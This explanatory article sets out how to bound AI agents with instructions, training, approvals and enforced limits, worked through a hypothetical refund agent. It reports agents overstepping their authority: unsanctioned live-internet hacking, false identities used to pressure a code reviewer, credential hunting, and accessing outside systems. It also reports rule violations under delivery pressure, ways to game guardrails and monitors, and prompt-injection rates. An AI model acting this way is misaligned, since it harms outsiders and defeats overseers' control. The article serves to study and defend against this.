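# Guardrails for AI agents: setting limits an agent cannot get round while leaving it free to act

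## What it means to bound an agent, and why autonomy makes it hard

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by choosing and using tools. People use agents to write and run code, manage files and answer customers, among other things. Much of their value comes from their freedom to work out the steps alone, but that freedom also lets them take steps nobody wanted. A guardrail is anything used to keep an agent's actions within limits, whether an instruction, training, a check or a technical barrier. The boundary is the line between what an agent has authority to do and what it does not. In May 2026, six cyber-security agencies from five countries issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access.

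### How an agent acts

A chatbot answers and stops, but an agent works in a loop of planning, acting, checking the result and adjusting. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a traveller who asks Claude, the company's model, to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude reads each photo, picks out the vendor and the amount, and files the expense. Then the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude might notice that it does not know the cap, and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again. A fixed script with no step for this would have failed. Claude can carry on, but nobody could have reviewed all its steps beforehand, because it chose some of them only after the system flagged the charge.

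The model only produces text. To do anything else, such as run a command, send an email or issue a refund, it makes a request known as a tool call. Software around the model reads the request and carries it out. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, divides each turn of the loop into an observation, a memory lookup, a proposed action, a validation and an execution. The gap between proposal and execution matters most here because a program or a person can intervene then. Tool calls usually have a fixed form, with a named operation and labelled values, which makes them easier to check. A program can compare a refund amount with a limit far more easily than it can interpret a paragraph.

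Suppose a shop uses an agent that can read orders, issue refunds and send emails. It handles 1,000 refund requests a week and makes about five tool calls on each, or roughly 5,000 calls a week. Of the week's refunds, 950 average $40 and 50 average $600. The small ones total $38,000 and the large ones $30,000, so 5% of the refunds account for 44% of the money.

### Capability, access and authority

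An agent's capability is what it can do with its skill and tools. Its access is the files, accounts, systems and money it can reach. Its authority is what it has permission to do. Suppose a customer writes to the shop about a broken lamp. The refund agent is capable of reading any order, and its login reaches every order in the database, but its authority for this request covers only the lamp order. The agent could easily look up a neighbour's purchases with a technically valid query, but doing so would exceed its authority.

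Computer security has often treated access as authority. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define "authorize" as granting someone access to certain information. This works tolerably for people, who have their own sense of which records the job requires. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, argue that an agent with a person's login has the person's access without their habit of restraint. In their example, an agent is asked to summarise one engineering project, but its login can read many. The database accepts a read of any of them as valid, though the task requires only one.

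Several recent designs therefore record the two separately. *Agent libOS* (2026) keeps one record of which operations an agent may request and another of what its current task covers, so that a broad permission cannot widen a narrow task. (It calls the permissions "capabilities", an old security term for a kind of unforgeable ticket, not a skill.) *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that could write a valid order to a stockbroker but is not authorized to place one.

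Problems tend to arise when an agent's access lets it do more than the user has authorised. An overeager action is an unauthorised step that an agent takes to help the user. For example, the refund agent reads a complaint about the lamp, sees two other late parcels on the account, and refunds those as well. Someone else can exploit the same gap through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads, such as a customer's message, to redirect the agent from its user's task. In both cases, the agent's access sets the limit on the harm. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage an agent could do with its access. They reduce it by applying least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task needs.

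### Four kinds of guardrail

The easiest guardrail to add is an instruction. The shop writes "never refund an order without proof of damage" into the text the agent receives at the start. This works only if the model interprets the rule correctly and gives it enough weight at every step against everything else in its input. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a security analysis of agents, points out that the rule arrives in the same input as the untrusted material it is supposed to control, so that material can override it, however careful the wording.

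A developer can also build limits into the model itself by training it to refuse certain requests or to pause when a task is ambiguous. Anthropic, for example, includes ambiguous situations in Claude's training and reinforces the choice to pause. These limits are present in every deployment, including those whose owners wrote poor instructions, but they depend on the training carrying over to situations it did not include. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) calls such controls useful but without guarantee, and notes that a process that weakens a bad behaviour without removing it leaves an opening for hostile prompts.

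Judgement requires a person or an action classifier to approve an action before the agent takes it. An action classifier is a model that assesses whether a proposed tool call is safe and authorised. The protection depends on how good the judge is, how much the judge can see, and whether the judge is still attentive. People suffer from approval fatigue, becoming less attentive as they face more requests. A classifier does not tire, but it has a miss rate, the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it blocks.

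An enforced limit comes from something outside the model and holds no matter what the model decides. It may be a policy check, an allowlist or a sandbox. A policy check is a program that allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules. An allowlist names what the agent may use or contact, and everything else is refused. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits the files, programs and networks the agent can reach. If the shop's payment system refuses any refund larger than the price paid, neither a confused agent nor a hijacked one can refund more than that. How well a limit works depends on where it is placed, how secure it is and how good its rule is.

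A guardrail that sits outside the agent is not necessarily an enforced limit in this sense. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) separates "neural" guardrails, in which another model judges the agent, from "symbolic" ones, which apply fixed rules. It notes that some systems built to be deterministic still rely on a language model to write or run the rules. Even a very good classifier's verdict is a model's estimate, so it belongs here with human judgement rather than enforced limits.

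### Three ways to game a guardrail

An agent can game a guardrail in three ways just by trying to complete its task, without malice and perhaps without being aware of it.

An agent can follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. A teenager who must be in bed by ten does the same by getting into bed at ten and watching films until two. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates because they cause reboots.

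An agent can reach a forbidden result by a route the rule does not cover, just as an employee can use a phone to open a website that the office network blocks. Better models do not obviously help. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post of May 2026, reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

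An agent can also get round a limit by influencing whoever judges its actions. Suppose an employee files a dinner with friends as "client entertainment", and the manager, who sees only the form, signs it. Human approvers and classifiers are often in the manager's position, since much of what they read about an action is text that the agent wrote.

Each problem needs a different fix. A rule that agents follow too literally needs rewriting, an open route needs closing, and a judge who hears only the agent's account needs evidence from another source. Adding a second classifier doesn't help with a route that neither classifier can detect.

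### What a limit costs

The risk of a deployment is the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which made its developers more productive. Anthropic writes that it would have rejected this outright a year earlier. It attributes the change to training and safeguards, which had made failure less likely, even though the potential damage had kept growing with the models' abilities and access.

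Agents can become riskier even as they fail less often. If failures become a tenth as likely but twenty times as damaging, the risk doubles. Anthropic, which sells agents, thinks the balance now strongly favours adopting them as long as someone can cap the damage. But it held back one model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 because it judged the blast radius too high. The government agencies, writing in the same month, advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

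Giving an agent more access increases both its usefulness and the damage it can do. A refund agent that can only read orders can't pay out money by mistake, but it can't settle refunds either. With the refund tool, it can take $68,000 of weekly work off the staff, but without a cap it could also mistakenly pay out everything in the payment account.

How much useful work a restriction blocks depends partly on what kind of rule it applies. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that sends email and moves money. One policy caps the total it may transfer to any recipient in a day, and another stops it from sending anything after the user revokes access. A program can check both exactly. A third policy forbids emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list. Deciding whether a message contains personal information means interpreting it, which only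 a fallible judge can do.

For rules of that last sort, Ray states the trade-off as a theorem, borrowing a classical result in statistics. If the judge's information is fixed and the owner will tolerate a miss rate of β, there is a lowest possible false-alarm rate, roc(β), that no rule or combination of judges using the same information can beat. As β shrinks, roc(β) either stays level or rises. At the extreme, a guardrail that blocks everything misses nothing but is useless. Better information can lower the whole curve, so a judge who sees the courier's delivery record as well as the customer's complaint may be able to cut both errors. The theorem assumes that blocking an action does not change what the judge sees next. Agents often break this assumption because a blocked agent may try something else, and test scores collected without any blocking can then mislead.

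*Kairos* (2026) describes the same tension in system design: whether an action is authorised often depends on an intention that nobody can spell out in advance, so a yes-or-no monitor must lean towards either refusing legitimate work or letting attacks through. Exact rules avoid the monitor's errors of judgement, but they can also block legitimate requests. For example, a $100 cap on refunds can be applied without misreading an amount, but it stops a customer with a broken $600 sofa from getting the money back.

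Millstone and colleagues placed a policy boundary between agents running on four different models and mock versions of two workplace ticketing systems, then compared these agents with ones that had only instructions. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent or its answer, or if a forbidden action went through. In the main comparison, the boundary cut the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%, but it also cut the share of requests fulfilled from 79.1% to 60.9%. The share of tasks completed both usefully and safely still rose by 21.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2), so much of the unrestricted agents' success must have involved violations. The result is encouraging, but the researchers have a stake in it because they work at Redpanda Data, which runs a production version of the system. The tasks also deliberately put protected data and forbidden actions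 in the agents' way. Ordinary refund work would have fewer such traps, so the drop in fulfilled requests would probably matter more there.

### What "cannot be gamed" assumes

An enforced limit holds whatever the model decides, but only while the check covers every action, the agent cannot alter the check, and the rule matches what its author meant. A claim that a boundary "cannot be gamed" is a claim that all three conditions hold.

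The first two date from a study for the United States Air Force. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, faced a problem with a family resemblance to this one. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and to write their own programs on it, so the machine would be running code that nobody could assume to be friendly. Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a running program to use data, devices or other programs with what that program's user has authority to use. He set three requirements for the mechanism that does this:

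- it must be tamper-proof;
- it must always be invoked;
- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test.

The size requirement came from experience with operating systems, which then ran to more than 100,000 instructions, nearly all with full privileges. Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate them. A large language model is even harder to inspect, but the program that checks its refunds might fit on a page.

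Saltzer and Schroeder turned related ideas into a list of general design principles, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles*, a set of lecture slides. Complete mediation means that the system checks authority for every access to every object. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. The list also includes least privilege and fail-safe defaults. Fail-safe defaults are the reasoning behind an allowlist: if the designer forgets a case, the system refuses it and someone soon complains, whereas a gap in a list of prohibitions can go unnoticed for years. An enforced limit on an agent most needs simplicity and complete mediation, but Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that these two had "failed to thrive" while least privilege had become a staple of security practice.

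Complete mediation is hard because agents have many ways to act. According to *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), mediation is complete only if the agent, including every process that runs on its behalf, has no way to act that bypasses the check. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) counted 15 routes by which an agent's decision can turn into an effect. By their analysis, five of these escape any check placed above the kernel, the innermost layer of the operating system. They tested only four of the routes live, so most of the analysis rests on reasoning about designs. A monitor in the kernel can detect nearly every action but not its content. It could record that a program opened a connection, but not that the connection carried a $600 refund. In the shop, a check on the refund tool does not cover email, so an agent that promises a customer $600 in writing may have committed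 the shop to paying it.

Protecting the check from the agent is more familiar work. Millstone and colleagues assume that the agent cannot choose which policy applies to it, fake its identity or bypass the boundary. They keep the login to the underlying system behind the check, so the agent never holds it.

The 1972 requirements don't specify what the rule itself should be. Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to test concerns whether engineers have built it correctly. He described the mechanism as a device for containment and wanted a separate formal statement of what "secure" meant. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) likewise argues that a reference monitor for agents enforces whatever policy it receives, and that the concept does not determine which approvals or evidence an action should need. The shop's payment system can guarantee that no refund exceeds the price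 paid, but an agent that paid every fraudulent request in full would pass that check, even though the shop wanted to refund only people with a fair claim.

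## Why trusting the agent to behave is not enough

Even a well-behaved agent can do a good deal of harm, and a month without problems is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Enforced limits take work to build and block some legitimate requests, so the shop might still prefer to pick a well-behaved model, watch it handle refunds for a month and, if nothing goes wrong, give it free use of the payment account.

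### Four causes of harmful actions

In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post about its coding agent, John Hughes gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager. It may misjudge what its action will affect. Someone may have hijacked it through prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned, which usually means it pursues a goal of its own.

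Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one case, an overeager agent met a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching for other credentials that might work. It was trying to finish the task, but the credentials could have been meant for a different one. Another case looks like an honest mistake. A user asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a computing cluster, and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name, which could have been someone else's.

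Neither case requires bad intent. Hughes says overeager behaviour is tricky to catch because the reasoning behind it is ordinary problem-solving carried too far, with nothing hostile to find. The refund agent could similarly pay the wrong one of two customers called J. Martin, and a test for malice would not predict that mistake.

A model doesn't have to be malicious for prompt injection to work either; it only has to be fooled sometimes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a model released to a few vetted partners that June, gives results for attacks planted in web pages. Professional testers' attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against the model alone. Anthropic's existing safeguards around the model cut this to 6.5%, and an updated set cut it to zero across 129 scenarios. The zero may overstate the protection, since Anthropic wrote the update in response to the earlier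 results on the same test. Still, the model was the same throughout, so the whole improvement came from the safeguards around it.

Hughes writes that Anthropic does not currently see models with goals of their own in practice. If he is right, the everyday danger comes from agents that are trying to help.

### How rare failures add up

Suppose each of an agent's actions has a probability p of being bad, independently of the others. The chance that one action is fine is 1 − p, and the chance that n in a row are fine is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one bad action is therefore

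1 − (1 − p)^n.

The shop's agent makes about 5,000 tool calls a week. If one call in 10,000 is bad, the chance of at least one bad call in a week is 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or about 39%. Over four weeks it is 86%. To get the weekly chance down to 1%, the shop would need an agent that makes only one bad call in about 500,000.

By the same arithmetic, the trial month is weak evidence that the agent is reliable. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 calls has about a 14% chance of making 20,000 calls without a failure. The shop could see no failures during the trial and then average one every fortnight.

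The rate assumed here, one in 10,000, is close to the upper limit Anthropic found when monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5. The model circumvented restrictions to reach a user's goal in less than 0.01% of completions, meaning individual outputs from the model. The shop's own rate could be well above or below one in 10,000, because a completion is not the same as a tool call, some of the workarounds may have done no damage, and the monitor counts only those it catches.

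The assumption of independence matters more. Every call comes from the same model with the same instructions, so whatever causes one bad call will probably cause more. Suppose an unclear line in the returns policy makes the agent mishandle sofa claims, and bad calls always come in batches of ten. The average is still one bad call in 10,000, but the chance of having any in a given week drops to about 5%. When a batch does occur, the shop makes ten wrong refunds of $600 each and loses $6,000.

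Anthropic's prompt-injection tests show this kind of bunching. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.45% of them succeeded against Mythos 5 without added safeguards. If those successes had been independent, about 24 of the scenarios would have had at least one, but only eight did. Correlated failures make quiet periods longer and bad ones worse, so a trial month is even less informative. They also make it less effective to have a second copy of the model check the first, because both copies may misread the same policy in the same way.

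### What happens under pressure to deliver

An agent's failure rate also depends on what its owner asks of it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. Each scenario gives the agent a role, rules, a task with several steps and a sandbox of files and scripts. In one, the user asks the agent to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but the database holds only 30, plus 25 whose lab results fall just outside the limit. One model treated the 25 results as data-entry errors, without evidence, and overwrote them.

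Each scenario has one version that orders the agent to secure the outcome and another that only mentions what depends on it. A panel of AI models scored each run from 0 to 5 for severity, and a median score of 3 or more counted as an intentional violation.

The study first appeared in December 2025 and was later revised with 2026 models. Violation rates across 12 models ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine of the 12 had rates of 25% or higher. Explicit orders to deliver led to more violations overall, but models also broke the rules without them. In 109 pairs of runs the model broke the rules under both wordings, in 50 only when ordered to deliver, and in 30 only under the softer wording.

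Ignorance of the rules explains little of this. When the researchers later asked the models to judge their own violations, seven of the 11 models that had committed any recognised at least 82% of them as unethical. Context also had a large effect. Two of the scenarios involve nearly the same statistical check on experimental data, but in one the agent is preparing a journal submission and in the other a grant renewal. The models cheated in 66.7% of the journal runs and 4.5% of the grant runs, so anyone who had tested only the grant version would have trusted them far too much.

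Li and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test and say that it cannot be used to estimate how often deployed agents misbehave. The scenarios are synthetic, and no human checked the AI judges' scores. The rate of zero is also uncertain because it comes from only 40 scenarios, and the researchers put the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval at 8.8%.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, replaces the AI judges with a program that checks whether the agent touched something it had to leave alone. It gave 12 open models office tasks that nobody could complete without breaking a rule. The user was away, so the only proper course was to stop and report back. In some runs, the researchers also told the agent to finish the task, and software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. Together, these changes raised the violation rate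 from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rules were in internal documents, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user had stated the same rules directly.

In the runs with persistence, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared in the agent's input. Violation rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, but so does an innocent-looking instruction such as "clear the refund queue by Friday".

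### AISI's agents on the open internet

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its agents acting against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare two simulated computer networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

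In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused to accept the code. AISI has found no real-world harm from these cases, though it says several came close and that preventing harm depended on people being vigilant.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped from their sandbox. The public had little protection except the models' own disposition. AISI had switched off the filters that the models' developers use to block dangerous cyber activity, which is common practice when testing what a model can do. It had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with safety training.

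AISI attributes the behaviour to agents persistently pursuing the task they had been set. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, which probably made the behaviour worse. But agents also overstepped when they had everything they needed.

The institute urges caution in drawing conclusions from this. It saw a small number of events under unusual conditions, partly enabled by its own design choices, and it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It is also unsure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they do not amount to 19 separate failures. The runs weren't fully independent either, because one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used.

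AISI's lesson for other testers is that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". It now requires a positive reason for granting internet access and is building monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Nobody had intended them to be online, whereas AISI knew that its agents were. As at AISI, the usual cyber filters were off.

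The models interpreted their situation in different ways. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated. An internal research model ran tests, wrongly concluded it was inside a replica of the internet, and stopped only when it recognised the name of a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it, because the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's and the exercise network could reach it. It made this mistake about the same company in four runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took the outside machines to be part of the exercise. It had tried eight times to abandon the task, but another configuration error prevented it.

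Opus 4.7, which assumed permission it did not have, committed no violations in Li and colleagues' benchmark. The benchmark tests for a different failure, breaking a rule to reach a target, and the model's perfect score there evidently didn't carry over to other kinds of temptation.

On 30 July, when Anthropic knew of three incidents, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to think their targets were part of a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. It now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models as well as the configuration error. Biased reasoning means interpreting the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness means being willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

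Several experiments led to the change. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at only about 1% of its steps. The researchers then replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might be real, but behaved much the same. It stopped continuing by the same route only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of the replays.

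Further proof that the company was real had no effect on Opus 4.7, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%. A more forceful note from the operator cut it to zero.

The most important result for the shop is that a reminder became much less effective within a few turns. When Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to stay within the task's scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the next step, it stopped in only 40%. The shop puts its refund rules at the top of the agent's input, so they may be many steps back by the time the agent issues a refund.

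These findings come from a handful of transcripts, other models did much of the grading, and Anthropic is assessing its own product. But the revised account is easier to believe because it is less flattering to Anthropic than the original. METR, an independent evaluation group, is also investigating.

The case also shows that Hughes's four causes can be hard to separate. Anthropic calls the behaviour misaligned but found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned task. Mythos 5 looks more like an overeager agent whose mistake about the simulation was not entirely honest. An owner who worries only about models with secret aims would have missed this behaviour.

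### What good behaviour is still worth

One objection is that these are faults in particular models, which developers can train out. This is a strong objection, because no barrier is complete. In both sets of incidents the network barrier was missing, by choice at AISI and by accident at Anthropic, and what happened next depended largely on the model. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents, but it also says that Claude should behave well when other layers fail. The shop's refund cap doesn't cover email, so the shop also benefits from a model that is disinclined to promise customers money.

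Training can also make a difference. Anthropic recreated the incidents as simulated exercises that the model could not solve within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. On tasks that required crossing a sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it about 60% of the time, Opus 5 tried 15% of the time, and Mythos 5.1 never tried.

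The trend is less steady than those comparisons suggest. In the simulated hacking exercise, the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 21% and 22% of runs, fewer than either of the newer models. Mythos 5 was unusually bad, so part of the improvement since then only reversed an earlier decline. Anthropic warns against ranking its models too finely on these tests. In them, an automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour, and models that conclude the setting is fake are right. Other developers' records are also mixed. Li and colleagues compared nine pairs of older and newer models and found that the violation rate fell in five and rose in four. The rises were for Grok and GPT, and at least one of them, but none of the falls, was clearly larger than chance would explain.

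Anthropic's account of training Mythos 5 shows why an owner can't count on agents' behaviour to keep improving. The company trained two versions, one of which practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle and was rewarded only for accepting failure. Employees found the version without this practice much more usable. It scored slightly worse on the alignment tests, but within the range Anthropic was used to seeing, so the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out those exercises a mistake. It says it saw no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its pre-release testing, and a customer choosing between models would have had even less information.

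### Whether greater capability cancels the gain

A more pessimistic argument is that better behaviour doesn't reduce the risk at all, because people trust better models with more. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that the company compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who is careful but gets hired for more dangerous climbs. On this view, gains in caution and capability tend to cancel each other out. In its risk report, Anthropic noted that Mythos Preview was used more autonomously than its predecessors and was better at working around restrictions.

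Giving an agent more work could cancel out an improvement in its reliability. If its failure rate falls from one in 10,000 actions to one in 100,000, but its owner now gives it 50,000 actions a week instead of 5,000, the chance of at least one failure in a week is still 39%.

The system card for Mythos 5 describes a partial test. Anthropic took internal coding sessions in which a Claude model had acted destructively without proper authority, cut each one off just before that action, and had several models continue from there. Mythos 5 acted destructively about as often as Mythos Preview and more often than the less capable Opus 4.8. Its destructive actions also tended to have a wider impact, such as changing shared databases where another model might have damaged only local code. Such behaviour was still rare, and Anthropic flagged 1–2% of sessions.

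Mythos 5 was more capable than Opus 4.8 but no more cautious, and it was worse on both frequency and impact. It was better at resisting prompt injection. In the coding tests without added safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of attempts when the model reasoned before acting, about 16 times the rate for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 is more capable still, and it made no attempt to cross the sandbox boundary in the later tests.

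"Cancel" is therefore too strong as a general rule. A more capable model can do more damage with each failure, and it may fail more or less often depending on its training and the task. The system card doesn't show whether total damage rises or falls, because it scores impact on a ten-point scale that doesn't translate into money or harm. The shop won't know this about its next model either. But if its payment system caps total payouts at $15,000 a day, the agent can't refund more than that, whichever model the shop installs.

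## Deciding how much the agent may do alone

A daily cap limits what the refund agent can lose, but the shop still has to decide which refunds the agent may issue without asking anyone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that designers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They define autonomy as how far the designers intend the agent to operate without its user's involvement. A highly capable agent that must consult someone before every step therefore has little autonomy, and even a program that can only do sums has a lot if it runs all day with nobody watching. The shop could have the same model draft refunds for staff to send, or let it send them itself.

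### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. In the shop, the user is the staff member responsible for refunds, not the customer.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and does most of it. The agent helps on request. It may suggest an action but doesn't take it until the user agrees. A clerk would open the complaint about the lamp, and the agent might find the order or draft a reply. This level suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and people who are still learning the job.

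At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time. For example, the clerk might deal with the sofas while the agent deals with the lamps.

At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences along the way. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over. The clerk could tell the agent that a courier's photo counts as proof of damage, and the agent would then reassess the claim.

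At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval. This level suits work with many low-stakes decisions.

At level 5 the user is an observer who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. A clerk who saw the agent misreading sofa claims would have to shut down the whole refund queue to stop it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang think the risks of this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make an exception for agents in a sealed environment, and for material so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse.

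Moving an agent from level 5 to level 4 can add very little safety. Feng, McDonald and Zhang point out that if a level 4 agent needs only one easy approval to complete a risky task, its risk is similar to that of a level 5 agent. They also doubt that an agent can reliably tell which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies want the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide when a person must approve.

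### Rating each action

A single level of autonomy rarely suits everything an agent does. If staff had to approve every step, they would spend most of their time approving order lookups. The shop can instead list the actions the agent can take, rate each one, and set a level for it.

The agencies' guidance tells organisations to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the hardest to judge for a new agent, since a month without failures is only weak evidence that failures are rare. The shop can more easily work out in advance who would bear the harm and how soon anyone would notice.

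An incident in Australia shows why both matter. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and, as the Australian Signals Directorate noted, could not reverse this. The user got the booking and so had little reason to look for a problem, while the customer who lost a place had no control over the agent.

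The shop should therefore rate each action on four points:

- **Reversibility.** Staff can correct a wrong label on an order, but they can't recall an email.
- **Size of harm.** The shop should consider the worst plausible case as well as the usual one.
- **Who bears it.** Harm to outsiders calls for extra caution because it may never appear in the shop's accounts.
- **Time to notice.** If a mistake shows up only in the quarterly accounts, the agent could repeat it across some 12,000 small refunds.

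For the refund agent, the ratings might look like this:

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Plausible harm | Who bears it | When someone would notice | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the disputed order | Nothing to undo | Very small | Customer | Perhaps never | 5 (observer) |
| Refund up to $100 | Only if the customer pays it back | About $40 each | Shop | At the next accounts check | 5, under a daily cap |
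| Refund over $100 | Only if the customer pays it back | About $600 each | Shop | At the next accounts check | 4 (approver) |
| Send a standard email | No | Confusion | Customer | Within days | 5 (observer) |
| Send an email in its own words | No | A false promise or a privacy breach | Shop or another customer | Perhaps only in a dispute | 4 (approver) |

Treating standard emails and freely written replies as separate actions saves staff a lot of work. If the agent wrote every reply freely and staff spent two minutes checking each one, 1,000 replies a week would take about 33 hours to check. A standard email that takes its refund amount directly from the payment system needs no such check. The shop should remove the agent's access to other customers' orders instead of assigning it a level, because no refund requires it.

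The weakness of rating actions separately is that harmless ones can add up. One mistaken $40 refund hardly matters, but 500 of them cost $20,000. The shop therefore also needs to limit the total, and its $15,000 daily cap would stop a run of $40 refunds at the 375th.

The ratings also go out of date. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that outside bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that developers renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or environment change. A shop can apply the same rule without a certificate. If it gives the agent a tool for changing delivery addresses, it should rate that action before switching the tool on.

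### What review costs and what it saves

The $100 line in the table comes from comparing the cost of a review with the loss it prevents. Suppose a review takes two minutes and staff earn $30 an hour, so each review costs $1. Let p be the chance that a refund is wrong, c the share of wrong refunds that the reviewer catches, and L the amount lost on each one. Review pays for itself when

p × c × L > $1.

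Suppose 1% of the $38,000 in small refunds goes out by mistake each week, a loss of $380. Reviewing all 950 refunds would cost $950, so even a reviewer who caught every error would leave the shop $570 worse off.

If 2% of the $30,000 in large refunds goes out by mistake, the shop loses $600 a week. Reviewing all 50 refunds costs $50, so review pays for itself if it catches more than about 8% of the errors. At the same 2% error rate, a reviewer who catches half the errors breaks even on refunds of $100.

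Even a catch rate of 8% isn't guaranteed, because a tired reviewer may approve everything. Two minutes may also be too short to compare a photo, a courier's record and the customer's history. If a proper check takes ten minutes, reviewing the large refunds costs $250, and the reviewer has to catch about 42% of the errors to cover that cost.

The calculation also leaves out rare catastrophes. Suppose the payment account holds $500,000, and each week there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the agent empties it. That adds $500 to the average weekly loss, more than all the ordinary errors on small refunds, even though it would take about 19 years on average to happen. If the loss would bankrupt the shop, the average understates how much it matters. With the $15,000 daily cap, and staff who notice within a day, the same failure adds only $15 a week. The cap reduces this risk far more than reviewing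 lamp refunds would.

Harm to other people is missing too. When the agent wrongly refuses a claim, the customer loses the money and the shop's figures look slightly better. If the agent puts one customer's address in an email to another, it could harm the first customer far more than refusing any refund would.

The error rate can also rise. Once people learn that nobody checks claims under $100, more of them may make false ones. The shop could check a random one in ten small refunds for $95 a week. This would prevent few losses, but a careful reviewer would normally find about one error a week, so finding nine or ten would be a clear warning that the rate had risen.

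### What users do as they gain experience

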